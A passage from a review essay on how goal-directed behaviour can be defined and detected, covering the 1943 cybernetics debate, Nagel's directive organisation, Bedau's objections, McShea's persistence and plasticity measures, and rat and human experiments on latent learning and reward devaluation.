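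The third step is hard to deny. A clock that runs down during a thunderstorm has stopped in a definite relation to the storm. A better defence is that only the correlation to which behaviour is *directed* counts as a goal, and the 1943 definition does use that word. But final conditions and correlations were meant to explain what direction toward a goal is, so this defence assumes what they were supposed to explain. The mutuality in the second step makes the problem worse. When a cat catches a mouse, the mouse has also reached a definite correlation with the cat through its own running, though nobody thinks it was trying to be caught.

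Nahas also credits Taylor with raising a problem for the view that goals lie in the surroundings. Rosenblueth and colleagues held that nothing can reach a goal unless "signals from the goal" direct it at some point. Someone hunting for a pin that is not there clearly has a purpose, but receives no signals from the pin. Their remark about signals covers only successful pursuits, but they used it to support their claim that *all* purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, which would include failed searches.

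The phrase "signals from the goal" does not fit the thermostat well either. When the room is at 17 degrees and the goal is 20, the sensor registers 17 and receives no signal from the goal. The phrase works for the torpedo only because "goal" can shift in meaning from the final condition (hitting the ship) to the goal-object (the ship). The noise that reaches the torpedo before the collision comes from the ship, since the collision has not happened yet.

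Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year, complaining that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in the paper. In their best-known example, a car follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being or mechanical sense organs and controls were guiding it. The example opens *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback devices.

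They evidently expected the answer to be none. To conclude that the driverless car has a purpose, they needed two premises. The first is that the two cars behave alike, swerving when the man swerves and slowing when he doubles back. The second, which Nahas quotes from their reply, is that purpose must be "recognizable from the nature of the act" and not from any study of the structure and nature of the thing that acts. If both premises are true and the car with a driver has a purpose, so does the driverless one. The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise, and a critic has no reason to grant it. Someone who thinks that purposes involve desires can accept every fact about the two cars' movements and add that only one of the cars is guided by a desire.

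The example also includes the purpose before we have seen the car move. A driver who meant only to frighten the man would steer the same way until the last second, and if the man gets over a wall before then, the car's movements never show which purpose the driver had. In fairness to Rosenblueth and Wiener, this is equally uncertain with or without a driver, so it gives no reason to treat machines as a special case. But we can ask a driver what he was doing, and, as Taylor remarked in his reply, an agent does not have to watch his own behaviour to know his purpose.

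Rosenblueth and Wiener did change one rule, that only active behaviour can be purposeful. Nahas reports that they now allowed passive cases, such as the movement of a compass or a weighted roulette wheel. The soaring bird's behaviour can then count as purposeful again, but so can that of a compass needle, which settles into a definite relation with the earth's magnetic field much as Perry's moving body settles into rest. If someone pushes the needle aside and lets go, it swings back because the same force is still acting on it, which was Perry's reason for excluding the candle flame.

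The weighted wheel is awkward for a different reason, because one spin can look exactly like a spin of a fair wheel. Suppose a wheel has 37 pockets and the weight doubles the chance of number 17. In 370 spins, 17 will come up about 20 times, against about 10 on a fair wheel, and a watchful gambler might get suspicious. In 37 spins, it will come up about twice, against about once on a fair wheel, and nobody could tell the difference. So a single act does not reveal the wheel's purpose, if it has one. A long run would reveal the bias, but would look the same whether a cheat had weighted the wheel or a bearing had worn down.

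Rosenblueth and Wiener had also faulted Taylor for criticising their conception of purpose without offering his own. He accepted the criticism and offered one. On his account, behaviour is purposeful when an agent desires some object, event or state of affairs, believes that acting in a certain way will bring it about, and acts in that way. Neither the desire nor the belief has to be conscious. If a chair collapses under a man, we may say he believed it would hold him, even though he never thought about it. Taylor added that Perry had reviewed virtually the same thesis as Rosenblueth and Wiener's more than thirty years earlier, including the thermostat and steam governor.

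Explaining goals by desire and belief deals with both difficulties. The searcher wants a pin and believes there may be one in the sewing box, so finding a pin can be her goal even if the box has none. Opening the box also wakes the dog, but that is not her goal because she does not want to wake it.

This leaves two problems. First, a desire for a pin, when there is no pin for it to be related to, is about as puzzling as a search for one, so Taylor has moved the problem from the search to the mind without solving it. Second, our main evidence that the man believed the chair would hold him is that he sat down. If sitting down is enough for a tacit belief, Rosenblueth and Wiener could ask why a thermostat's switching on a boiler is not enough for a tacit belief that boilers warm rooms. Taylor would presumably say that a thermostat has no beliefs or desires. That is plausible, but he then needs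 an account of what beliefs are that does not simply infer them from what people do.

### A cat at an empty mousehole

Israel Scheffler took up both problems in *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959). His example of a missing goal-object is a cat crouching in front of an empty mousehole. The example is well chosen because it is harder to dismiss than the hunt for the pin, which someone might reject on the ground that only creatures able to think about absent things can look for them. The 1943 paper itself used a cat and mouse as an example of purpose, and Scheffler only removed the mouse.

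An obvious repair is to define the cat's goal by what the cat *would* do, but this makes the problem of multiple goals worse. The cat would pounce if a mouse came out, and this is true even if no mouse ever comes. Perry's hypothetical pin works in the same way. But the crouching cat would also drink a bowl of cream if somebody put one beside the hole. If what it would do with a mouse makes the mouse its goal, what it would do with the cream should make the cream its goal too, and we would have to say that it is crouching at the hole for cream. The problem is worse than for the original account because a cat might do far more things than it actually does.

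We could count an outcome as the goal of the cat's crouching only if the crouching helps to bring it about. When there is a mouse in the hole, this gives the right verdict, because crouching there helps the cat get the mouse, whereas it would get the cream just as easily lying on the sofa. But when the hole is empty, crouching there is no more help in getting a mouse than lying on the sofa. We could require instead that this sort of behaviour generally helps to catch mice, but that would not single out catching a mouse as the goal, because the same sort of behaviour also makes a cat's legs stiff.

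A defender of hypothetical goals can still point out that we can test for them by observation. We can offer the woman hunting for a pin a button, then a needle, then a pin, and see which of them ends the search. This procedure is sensible and often the best one, but it gives up Holt's claim that the outer object is part of the behaviour, and it makes purpose depend on events that mostly never happen. It also leaves open which endings count, since a fire alarm would end the search as surely as a pin would. To tell that the alarm interrupts the search while the pin completes it, we must already know what the goal is. Some goals are also impossible. People tried for centuries to construct, with ruler and compasses, a square equal in area to a given circle. This cannot be done, so there are no circumstances in which they would have succeeded.

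### Goals inside the system and goals in its past

Engineers have a neater reply: they locate the goal in the reference value. *The Things We Do* gives the example of a car's cruise control. When the driver presses a button at 65 miles per hour, that speed becomes the system's goal. If the road then climbs so steeply that the engine can manage only 50, the goal is still 65, even though the car does not reach that speed on the hill. The book also treats animal behaviour as the control of perception, which requires an intended perception to compare with the actual one. On this view, someone hunting for a pin compares what she sees in the drawer with what a pin would look like.

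This reply also handles multiple outcomes better than the previous one. A car on cruise control burns fuel, makes noise and gets nearer to the next town, but the cruise control compares only the car's speed with a set value. For a machine whose workings we know, this answers Taylor's question of how to pick out one goal without consulting anybody's wishes.

Still, if the goal is a value stored in the system, this concedes a good deal to Taylor, because the car's steady speed is then evidence of the goal rather than what constitutes it. Edward Tolman had made the same concession in 1928, when he agreed that he inferred purpose from behaviour. Rosenblueth and Wiener could accept the inference, but not a definition of purpose by the inner structure of the acting object, which their reply to Taylor had ruled out.

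The goal may also turn out to be narrower than we thought. A torpedo might steer by comparing the sound of propellers on its left and right. It keeps the difference between the two near zero, and it can do this by following a noisemaker towed on a long cable as well as by following a ship. Judged by the reference value, a torpedo that goes for the noisemaker has made no mistake, because its goal was only balanced sound, like the equal light on the two spots of Holt's animal. An engineer who says that the decoy fooled the torpedo is judging it by what the navy wanted. The woman with the sewing box, by contrast, wants more than something that looks like a pin. If she picks up a bit of bright wire, she will notice when she tries to use it, put it back and keep looking.

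The remaining reply appeals to past success. The cat waits at the empty hole because waiting at holes has brought it mice before. Those mice were real, so the explanation requires neither a mouse in this hole nor an idea of a mouse in the cat's head. It also explains why the goal is a mouse rather than cream, provided that waiting at holes has never brought the cat cream. Perry had something close to this in mind when he tied means and ends to learning.

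The drawback is that purpose no longer lies in present behaviour at all. Suppose a second cat has an owner who always puts its cream down by the mousehole. The two cats crouch in the same way, but one is waiting for a mouse and the other for cream, and a visitor could not tell which is which from the crouch. The account also excludes most thermostats and torpedoes, because they learn nothing. Perry would not have minded, but Rosenblueth and Wiener had built their theory for these machines.

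Past success also explains little when nobody has ever reached the goal. No alchemist had found the philosopher's stone. Alchemists had found other things by searching, which may explain why they searched, but not why they searched for the stone. Even an experienced cat's waiting has had several results, including mice, full stomachs and stiff legs. To say which of these the cat is waiting for, we have to know which of them kept it coming back.

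*Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology* discusses this kind of behaviour, which is shaped by its own past consequences, as when a rat presses a lever because pressing has brought food. The article supports the claim that some such behaviour is goal-directed, and finds that this agrees with common sense. But it adds that the way common sense handles certain counterexamples suggests that goal-directedness is closely connected to notions such as belief and desire. If so, appealing to past rewards may not replace the two things that Taylor said in 1950 were missing.

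The successes that explain an animal's behaviour need not be its own. Perry discussed birds that fly south at the first chill of autumn, before the cold has harmed them. The flight as a whole makes up for the winter as a whole by keeping the bird away from the cold that would have harmed it. A young bird on its first journey cannot have learned this from earlier winters. Perry thought natural selection could account for such responses as well as it accounts for simple reflexes, and he classed them as automatic. By his standard, the bird does not fly south in order to escape the winter, even if it has the instinct only because birds that left in time survived.

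## Goal-directedness as reaching the same end by different routes

A falcon hunting over a field heads for its prey wherever it starts, and flies around any hedge in its way. In the 1940s and 1950s, several philosophers and biologists hoped to define goals by such behaviour alone. An observer could then identify the falcon's goal without knowing anything about its desires, training or evolutionary history.

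The two facts are usually called plasticity and persistence. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, defines a system as plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by alternative causal paths, and as persistent if it compensates for disturbances, within a certain range, and so stays on course for the outcome. A disturbance is anything that would have prevented the outcome had the system not compensated.

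These two features help pick out one effect as the goal. A thermostat burns a different amount of gas on each cold day, but the room always ends up at 20 degrees, so the room's temperature is a better candidate for the goal than the amount of gas burned. Yet a thermometer on the wall also returns to the 20 mark every time, and neither definition explains why the heating is directed at the room's temperature and not at the thermometer's reading. A less contrived example is freshwater plankton, which change depth during the day. The philosopher Larry Wright wrote in 1973 that their goal was constant light, although the benefit was a constant supply of oxygen. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, thinks the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but agrees that a goal can accompany a benefit without being the same as it.

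### Circumstances and responses

R. B. Braithwaite, a Cambridge philosopher, defined plasticity in *Scientific Explanation* (1953) by the range of circumstances in which a system succeeds. Suppose a system starts in state *e*. Its field conditions, *f*, are everything in its surroundings that affects it from then on. Together *e* and *f* determine a chain of events, and some of these chains end in the outcome Γ. Braithwaite called the set of field conditions that lead to Γ the variancy:

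variancy = all *f* such that *e* and *f* together lead to Γ

Behaviour is plastic if the variancy has more than one member, and the larger the variancy, the more plastic the behaviour. For a heating system that starts in a room at 17 degrees, the field conditions include the weather and the windows. If the boiler can cope with nights down to −5 degrees, those nights belong to the variancy, and a night at −15 does not. For Braithwaite, plasticity depended on the variety of circumstances rather than the variety of means, so a single rigid movement that worked in all weathers would count as plastic.

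An observer can estimate the variancy from past trials without opening the machine, though the variancy also includes conditions that nobody has tried. But this definition counts a ball in a bowl and a pendulum as goal-directed. The ball, released at the rim, settles at the bottom despite draughts and small knocks, and the pendulum comes to hang straight down whichever way the wind has pushed it.

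Gerd Sommerhoff had published a more demanding definition in *Analytical Biology* (1950). He required the response to match the circumstances, and called this relation directive correlation. It involves an earlier state of affairs *C*, which influences both the later circumstances *E* and the system's response *R*, and an outcome *G* that follows only if *E* and *R* fit each other. If *f* assigns to each circumstance the response that would lead to *G*, the condition is:

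*R*(*c*) = *f*(*E*(*c*)) for every value *c* in some range of possible values of *C*

Let *C* be the temperature outdoors. If it is 10, 5 or 0 degrees, a house kept at 20 might lose 2, 3 or 4 kilowatts of heat, respectively. The thermostat switches the boiler on and off so that it supplies the same amount on average. Any other output would leave the house too hot or too cold. A heater fixed at 3 kilowatts would do just as well on a day at 5 degrees, but had the day been colder, the boiler would have supplied more heat and the heater would not. Directive correlation is therefore explicitly counterfactual, as Tugby notes.

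The ball seems to meet this condition too. A harder knock (*C*) sends it further up the side (*E*), where the bowl pushes it back more strongly (*R*). Sommerhoff therefore also required *E* and *R* to be independent variables, meaning that the laws of physics must allow any value of one with any value of the other. Ernest Nagel adopted this requirement, and most of the argument about the ball concerns his version.

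### Nagel's compensating parts

Nagel, a philosopher of science at Columbia University, set out his analysis in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and revised it in lectures published in 1977. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A system has parts whose states, *A*, *B*, *C* and so on, determine whether it is in a certain condition *G*.
2. The system is in *G*, and a change in one of these states alone would take it out of *G*. Nagel called this a primary variation.
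3. For every primary variation within some range, the other parts change in such a way that the system stays in *G* or returns to it.

A system that meets these conditions is "directively organised" toward *G*, and a wider range makes it more so. Nagel's favourite example was the blood of mammals, which is about 90 per cent water. When an animal drinks, its kidneys remove water from the blood faster and its muscles release less water into it. To apply the definition, one must know which parts vary and how each would respond, not only that the figure stays near 90 per cent.

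This is odd given why Nagel wanted a behavioural definition. The biologist Ernst Mayr had held that a process is goal-directed if an internal program, such as a genetic one, guides it. Nagel's main objection was that nobody can see the program, so our judgements about goals must rest on something else. Okasha replies that this confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how we can tell that it is. Okasha is right, and Nagel's objection would also defeat his own definition, since nobody can see the connections between kidneys, muscles and blood either.

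The thermostat meets all three conditions. When an open window lets out more heat, the boiler makes up for the loss. But the ball and the pendulum also meet the conditions. If someone moves the ball, the force on it changes in a way that brings it back. Nagel admitted that without some further condition, nearly everything that returns to equilibrium would count as goal-directed, and the concept would be superfluous. So he also required the variables to be independent, meaning that, within certain limits, the value of each at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others at that moment.

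At first sight this deals with the pendulum. For a bob of mass *m* at an angle *θ* from the vertical, the force drawing it back is

*F* = −*mg* sin *θ*

where *g* is the strength of gravity. Once the angle is fixed, so is the force. The same goes for a ball 5 centimetres from the centre of a given bowl. By contrast, a room at 17 degrees is compatible with a boiler that is on or off, because only a wire connects the two and someone could cut it.

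### Is the ball really excluded?

In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau tries six readings of Nagel's requirement and argues that all of them fail. The simplest reading, that at least two independent variables must govern the system, is too weak because a slightly modified pendulum satisfies it. If the bob hangs from a rubber band, its motion depends on the air temperature as well as on gravity. If the requirement is for two independent *restoring* forces, a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet meets it. Requiring the forces to be coordinated as well excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the same blood.

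Requiring the disturbance to be independent of the response would seem to exclude even a thermostat that works well, since a cold room and a burning boiler go together almost as reliably as angle and force. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield pressed this problem on Nagel, who responded in 1977 by setting aside any connection that the system itself brings about. His example was the governor of a steam engine, a pair of whirling arms that controls the supply of steam. If the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. Bedau answers that we can break the connection in the bowl too. If we shatter the bowl or slice off its sides, the ball can lie 5 centimetres from the centre without anything pushing it back.

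The two cases are not quite parallel, because unhitching the governor leaves its arms free to move, whereas shattering the bowl destroys what was pushing the ball. But the example is easily repaired by changing the bowl's shape instead. At the same position, the ball would be pushed harder in a steeper bowl, less hard in a shallower one and outward in an upturned one. Nagel's requirement excludes the ball only if we treat the bowl's shape as fixed while treating the thermostat's wiring as something that might have been different, and we don't have to treat the bowl that way.

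The last reading requires that the link between disturbance and response not be simple and direct. Bedau imagines a pendulum whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. That link is not simple, but the pendulum still has no goal.

Bedau concludes that the ball is not goal-directed because it lacks value. If the same ball and bowl served as an organ of balance in an animal, they would be part of a goal-directed system because the animal would benefit. The ball would roll exactly as before, so if Bedau is right, no study of its motion could show whether it was part of such a system. But the example may show only that the ball has acquired a function. A coat peg also has a function, holding up coats, without having that as a goal.

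A simpler response is to count the ball as goal-directed, but only to a low degree. Nagel's definition allows for degrees, and the ball recovers from small knocks but stays on the floor once it has gone over the rim. Bedau objects that this would make nearly everything goal-directed and would assign the wrong goals to faulty systems. For example, a thermostat set to 20 degrees whose sensor reads three degrees low will hold the room at 23 as steadily as a sound one holds it at 20. A behaviourist can answer the second objection by saying that the faulty thermostat does aim at 23 and that only the householder wanted 20. The first objection is harder to answer, though a scale on which a ball scores almost nothing and a falcon scores highly would still be useful.

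### Laws that mention the goal

Charles Taylor (not the Richard Taylor who debated Rosenblueth and Wiener) proposed in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964) that some behaviour occurs because a goal requires it, and that this can be a law in its own right. Perry had set much the same condition in 1917, requiring that the action occur if it leads to the result and not otherwise.

Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, gives the idea an exact form. Say that an animal is *A*/*G* if its situation and its construction are such that, if it soon does *A*, it will become *G* shortly afterwards. The law is then:

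for any action *a*, whenever the animal is *a*/*G*, it does *a*, if it physically can

An animal whose goal is eating will climb when climbing would lead to eating, and kill when killing would. (Read literally, the law also makes it take both of two paths to the same fruit, but Bennett says that he is leaving complications out.)

No real animal obeys this law. If Bennett decided to feed an animal only when it lay down and stood up three times in quick succession, it would go hungry because it could not know about the arrangement. He therefore changes the condition to "whenever the animal *registers* that it is *a*/*G*", where registering is a broader notion than believing.

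He also says that such a law is worth having only if it covers cases that no single mechanical rule does. Suppose an animal regularly does something that gets it away from leopards. If one kind of smell always sets off one pattern of muscle movements, and this covers every case, the mention of leopards adds nothing and we should drop it. But no such rule covers an animal that responds to growls as well as smells and climbs or hides as the situation demands, so there the law about leopards is worth having.

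The thermostat fails this test because "whenever the sensor reads below 20, the switch closes" covers everything it does. The ball and the pendulum fail because mechanics covers everything they do. The torpedo that turns toward the louder side seems to fail too, although it was the model of a purposeful machine in 1943. Some will think the test is too strict. It is also unclear how to count rules, since anyone can turn twenty mechanical rules into one by writing "or" between them. Bennett prefers a mechanistic explanation to a teleological law even if it takes two or three rules, but he does not say what counts as one rule.

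### Finding feedback from outside

Another way to exclude the ball is to require negative feedback, as the 1943 paper did for teleological behaviour. In *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’* (1971), Wimsatt pointed out that Richard Taylor, Scheffler and others had mainly attacked the 1943 paper's "black box" assumptions, and that feedback itself had received too little scrutiny. One question is whether an observer can identify feedback without looking inside the system.

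Two imaginary heating systems show why this is difficult. In both, the temperature of the room is the temperature outdoors plus whatever the heating adds. The first system measures the room and has feedback. The second measures only the air outside and has none:

first system: heating = 9 × (20 − room)

second system: heating = 18 − 0.9 × outdoors

A little algebra gives the same result for both:

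room = 18 + 0.1 × outdoors

Both rooms are at 19 degrees when it is 10 degrees outside, and at 18 when it is freezing. An observer could not tell which system she was watching from a record of indoor and outdoor temperatures, however long. If someone opens a window that would cool an unregulated room by 10 degrees, the first room cools by 1 degree and the second by 10. This distinguishes the two systems, but an engineer could give the second one a window sensor as well. Each new disturbance rules out some devices without feedback but leaves others, whereas inspecting the wiring would settle the question at once.

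The second system shows Sommerhoff's directive correlation perfectly well over changes in the weather, since the cold outside governs both the loss of heat and the response to it. So the definitions differ in what they count and also in what an observer needs in order to apply them:

| Definition | Thermostat | Ball and pendulum | What an observer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braithwaite's plasticity | Counts | Count | Observed trials, extended to untried conditions |
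| Sommerhoff's directive correlation | Counts | Count, unless independence excludes them | Counterfactuals about circumstances and responses |
| Nagel's compensating parts | Counts | Excluded only if the bowl's shape and the pendulum's build are taken as fixed | Counterfactuals and knowledge of parts |
| Charles Taylor's law, in Bennett's form | Fails | Fail | Counterfactuals, and a search for simpler rules |
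| Negative feedback | Counts | Fail | Knowledge of parts |

Only Braithwaite's definition comes close to needing observed behaviour alone, and it is also the one that most clearly lets in the ball.

### Fields and measurements

Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, has looked for the source of plasticity and persistence outside the system. *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) summarises his view that a goal-directed thing moves within a larger field that directs it. For a bacterium swimming toward food, the field is the changing concentration of food in the water. For someone groping along a dark wall for the light switch, it is the shape of the wall. The field can turn the bacterium toward the food wherever it starts and wherever a current carries it.

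McShea's account fits some cases of missing goals fairly well, since a wall guides a hand searching for a switch whether or not the switch is there. It fits an alchemist less well, because nothing around him indicates where the philosopher's stone might be. It also does not exclude a ball in a bowl, which the bowl and gravity direct from any starting point. McShea can treat the ball as a very weak case of goal-directedness because he was looking for a structure common to goal-directed systems, not a strict definition.

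Lee and McShea put the hunt for a definition aside and measure the two features instead. Persistence is the tendency to move toward the goal, with chance taken out:

*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*)

*N* is the number of moves, *G* is the number that go toward the goal, and *R* is the proportion that would do so if the thing moved at random. A random mover scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Plasticity depends on how much longer the journey becomes when the starting point is further away:

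*Q* = 1/*S*

where *S* is the slope of a graph of journey length against starting distance. Something that always takes the shortest path has a slope of 1 and scores 1.

They tried the measures on *E. coli* bacteria in a channel with an attractive chemical at one end. In one stretch of the channel, 14,510 of 27,803 moves went toward the chemical. With *R* at 0.5, this gives a persistence of about 0.04, a very slight bias. They also had a person search forty times for a hidden heat source by touching a metal plate with one finger. Close to the source, 89 of 136 moves went nearer to it, and the persistence was 0.44 after correction for the edges of the plate. Plasticity was higher for the bacteria, at 0.71 or 0.50 depending on the finishing line, than for the person, at 0.18.

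Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness is a matter of degree and may be two or more partly separate things. The first conclusion is well supported. The second relies on a contrast between the bacteria and the person, although Lee and McShea warn that the set-ups were too different for a meaningful comparison. The finishing lines were also arbitrary points in the channel, and the calculation included only the bacteria that reached them.

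These measures can be calculated from recorded movements alone, but only by someone who already knows where the goal is. Lee and McShea make clear that they do not test whether something has a goal. For example, in a bowl of honey the ball would creep straight to the bottom. Every move would bring it closer and every journey would be the shortest possible, so it would score 1 on both measures. A pendulum that loses a tenth of its reach with each swing spends only slightly more than half its time moving inward, so its persistence is about 0.02. It travels 19 times its starting distance before coming to rest, so its plasticity is about 0.05. The ball and the pendulum score differently because of friction.

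### Replies about observers and obstacles

All these arguments assume that we know in advance that a falcon has a goal and a ball does not. Okasha questions this assumption. Mayr and Nagel both treated the cases people agree on as data and took goal-directedness to be a natural kind, a category that exists in nature regardless of how we classify things. But "goal-directed" is not a technical term in biology, and biologists do not use it much. If there is no such kind, our feeling that the ball has no goal is weaker evidence against a definition than Bedau supposes.

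In *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, Samengo (2017) argues that whether a system's behaviour is goal-directed depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary. When many starting states lead to one end, the end no longer shows where the system started. But the basic laws of physics are reversible, so that information must have gone somewhere else. Samengo's example is a gas in two chambers, with a demon at a door between them that lets molecules pass only from right to left. The gas gathers on the left wherever its molecules began, as if shrinking were its goal. If we include the demon's memory in the system, however, the starting positions are still recorded, and different beginnings no longer lead to the same end. Once the observer has drawn the boundary, whether many beginnings lead to one end inside it is a matter of fact.

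Goals that are never reached cause a different problem. Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole would catch a mouse if one appeared, but it would go for cream too, so what it would do doesn't show which one it is waiting for. Tugby adds that claims about what the cat would do also fail in ways familiar from work on dispositions, such as fragility or a wire's being live. If a machine cuts off the power the instant anything touches a live wire, the wire is live, but no current would flow if we touched it. Similarly, the cat's owner might offer it salmon the moment a mouse appeared. The cat would then leave the mouse alone, even though it had been waiting for one.

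Requiring the cat to keep the relevant psychological state for long enough would bring back the internal states that the definition was meant to avoid. It would also not be enough, since something outside the cat might get in its way. Woodfield suggested adding "if there had been no obstacles". But nobody could list every possible obstacle, and if an obstacle is just whatever prevents the outcome, the claim becomes that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it, which is true of any cat and any mouse.

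Tugby thinks goal-directedness may instead be a real and irreducible property, a kind of power that explains how a system would behave but is distinct from that behaviour. This would not make goals harder to discover. Fragility raises the same puzzles, and people still find out which cups are fragile. An observer would still learn what the falcon was after by watching it fly round hedges, but this behaviour would only be a sign of its goal.

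## Experiments that test for a goal by disturbing the behaviour

While an observer watching a falcon has to wait for a hedge to get in its way, a psychologist with a rat in a maze can add an obstacle, take away the food, or make the rat dislike it. Edward Tolman's dispute with his student Zing-Yang Kuo shows why such interventions are useful.

### What Tolman saw and what he inferred

In *Instinct and Purpose* (1920), Tolman set out to describe how purpose works rather than how it feels. He compared a human being to a slot machine, in which the pennies stand for sights and sounds, and the sweets that drop out stand for words and movements.

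Kuo was right, though, that Tolman inferred purpose from behaviour and did not observe it directly. Someone watching a rat in a maze sees it enter a dead end, back out, take another passage and eat. Saying that the rat was trying to get to the food adds a claim about what it would have done if the food had been elsewhere, which nobody has seen.

Tolman conceded this in 1928 but maintained that an inferred purpose was still objective. Nahas calls the compromise somewhat precarious because it placed the source of purpose inside the animal while treating purpose as only a feature of behaviour. The compromise looks better if "objective" means that other people can test the inference. In *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932), Tolman defined purpose partly by persistence, which an experimenter can test for by blocking the animal's way.

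The inference also faced a serious rival explanation from stimulus-response theorists, who held that training strengthens connections between what the rat senses and how it moves. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes their favourite analogy, a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing ones. In *Knowledge and Purpose as Habit Mechanisms*, Clark Hull sought to explain purpose itself in this way. A rat that had only learned the right series of turns would reach the food as quickly as one that wanted the food and knew where it was.

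*Place vs. Response Learning* quotes a list by Tolman and his colleagues of three things a rat might learn in a simple maze. It might learn to follow paths with a certain pattern of knotholes, to turn right at the junction, or to head for the place under the window where the food is. As long as the maze stays the same, all three produce the same run. But if the experimenter starts the rat from the opposite side of the junction, turning right takes it away from the window.

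### Food on the eleventh day

Tolman and C. H. Honzik published their best-known experiment in 1930. They put three groups of hungry rats through a maze of 14 T-shaped units, each offering a choice between the way on and a dead end. One group found food at the end from the first day and steadily improved. Another never found food and improved little. The third group found no food until the eleventh day. According to *Tell me why*, these rats caught up with the group that had always had food and even became faster.

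The unfed rats must have learned much of the maze in the first ten days, since they could hardly have learned 14 turns from a meal or two. Psychologists call this latent learning. The food gave the rats a reason to use what they knew. Until then, they made so many wrong turns that they seemed to be learning almost nothing.

Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, simulated a learner that stores its knowledge of the maze separately from its record of rewards. For each move, it estimates how often it will later visit each place, counting distant visits for less. It then calculates:

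value of a move = sum over all places of (expected visits × reward there)

Suppose a left turn leads to 0.8 expected visits to box A and 0.1 to box B, and a right turn leads to the reverse. While both boxes are empty, each turn is worth 0. If the experimenter puts a reward of 5 in box B, turning left is worth 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and turning right is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4. The learner now prefers the right turn, though it has learned nothing more about the layout. In the simulations, learners that had already spent 50 trials in a maze without rewards reached a newly added goal faster than learners new to the maze.

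People have drawn conclusions from latent learning that it does not support. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and criticised two persistent errors, the claims that the experiments prove learning needs no reward and that only Tolman's "cognitive map", an internal representation of the maze, can explain the results. *Tell me why* points out that getting out of the maze was itself a small reward.

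Menezes and colleagues describe an experiment by Karn and Munn in which some rats explored an empty maze until they reached the place where food would later be, and the experimenters then took them out. Other rats explored for as long, but the experimenters took them out from wherever they happened to be. The first group later learned faster. Release may have rewarded them for reaching the future food place, but Menezes and colleagues found a similar advantage in simulations without any reward during exploration, because trips that end at the future goal leave a better record of how to reach it. It therefore remains unclear whether the rats learned without reward, but in either case the food changed how they used what they had learned.

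Another of Tolman's experiments has fared worse. In 1946 he and two colleagues blocked the corridor that rats had learned to take to food and opened several new ones. The rats tended to choose the corridor that led most directly to the food, as if they had worked out a shortcut. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* reviews 46 experiments that tried to replicate this result, only a few of which succeeded. The original maze also had a light near the food, in both training and the test, so the rats may have been heading for the light. In *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension* (Wilson and Wilson, 2018), people went through a virtual copy of the maze without any such landmark and did not choose the direct corridor. Blocking the old route could not show whether the rats were heading for the food or the light, because the two were close together. Testing that required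 moving or removing the light.

### Two rats at a lever

Suppose two rats press a lever equally fast, and each press has been bringing them food pellets. One may be pressing to get pellets and the other out of habit, because the sight of the lever now sets off the movement. We can't tell which is which by watching them.

In *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested whether rats press a lever to get food. The rats earned one kind of pellet by pressing the lever and received another kind free. The experimenters then made some rats ill after they ate the earned pellets and others ill after they ate the free ones, so each group came to dislike one kind. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again, but no pellets. The rats that had come to dislike the earned pellets pressed less than the others.

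Both groups had been ill, so illness in general cannot explain the difference. Pressing no longer produced anything, so the rats could not learn during the test that it brought something unpleasant. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brought this kind of pellet and that this kind of pellet was unpleasant.

Adams reported in 1982 that the result depends on training. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less once they disliked them, but rats that had earned 500 went on pressing. This is a problem for any attempt to detect purpose by persistence alone, because the rat that keeps working for food it no longer wants is more persistent, yet the food explains its present behaviour less well. Longer training does not always have this effect. In 1985 Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found that rats remained sensitive to the value of their food after extensive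 training.

The evidence in people is weaker still. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained people to press buttons for two snacks, then let them eat one until they were tired of it. People trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, while people trained for three days kept pressing for it. But in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce inflexible behaviour through long training. A joint experiment by four laboratories, published by Eva Pool and colleagues in 2022, found no overall effect of the amount of training. A further analysis suggested that training might have the expected effect in people with little stress, but the laboratories had not planned that analysis.

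These failures concern the claim that long training turns purposeful acts into habits. They do not undermine inferring a goal when pressing drops, but they make continued pressing harder to interpret. A person who goes on pressing for crisps she does not want may be acting from habit or trying to please the experimenter. In the second case she has a purpose, but spoiling the crisps does not reveal it, because they are not what she is pressing for.

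### Powers's test for a controlled variable

William Powers, who had trained in physics and electrical engineering, made disturbance into a general method. His central claim, in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), was that a control system controls what it senses, and varies what it does in order to keep the sensed quantity near a reference value. His test for such a quantity goes roughly as follows:

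1. Guess what quantity the system is controlling.
2. Disturb it, and work out how much it should change if the system is not opposing the disturbance.
3. Measure how much it really changes.
4. If it changes far less than expected, stop the system from sensing it and see whether the control breaks down.

Powers tried this on people holding a handle in front of a screen. A short bar of light, the cursor, could move up and down the screen, and he asked them to keep it level with a row of dots. A computer meanwhile added a slowly changing random disturbance, which the person could not see or feel except through its effect on the cursor. In units of distance on the screen:

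cursor = handle + disturbance

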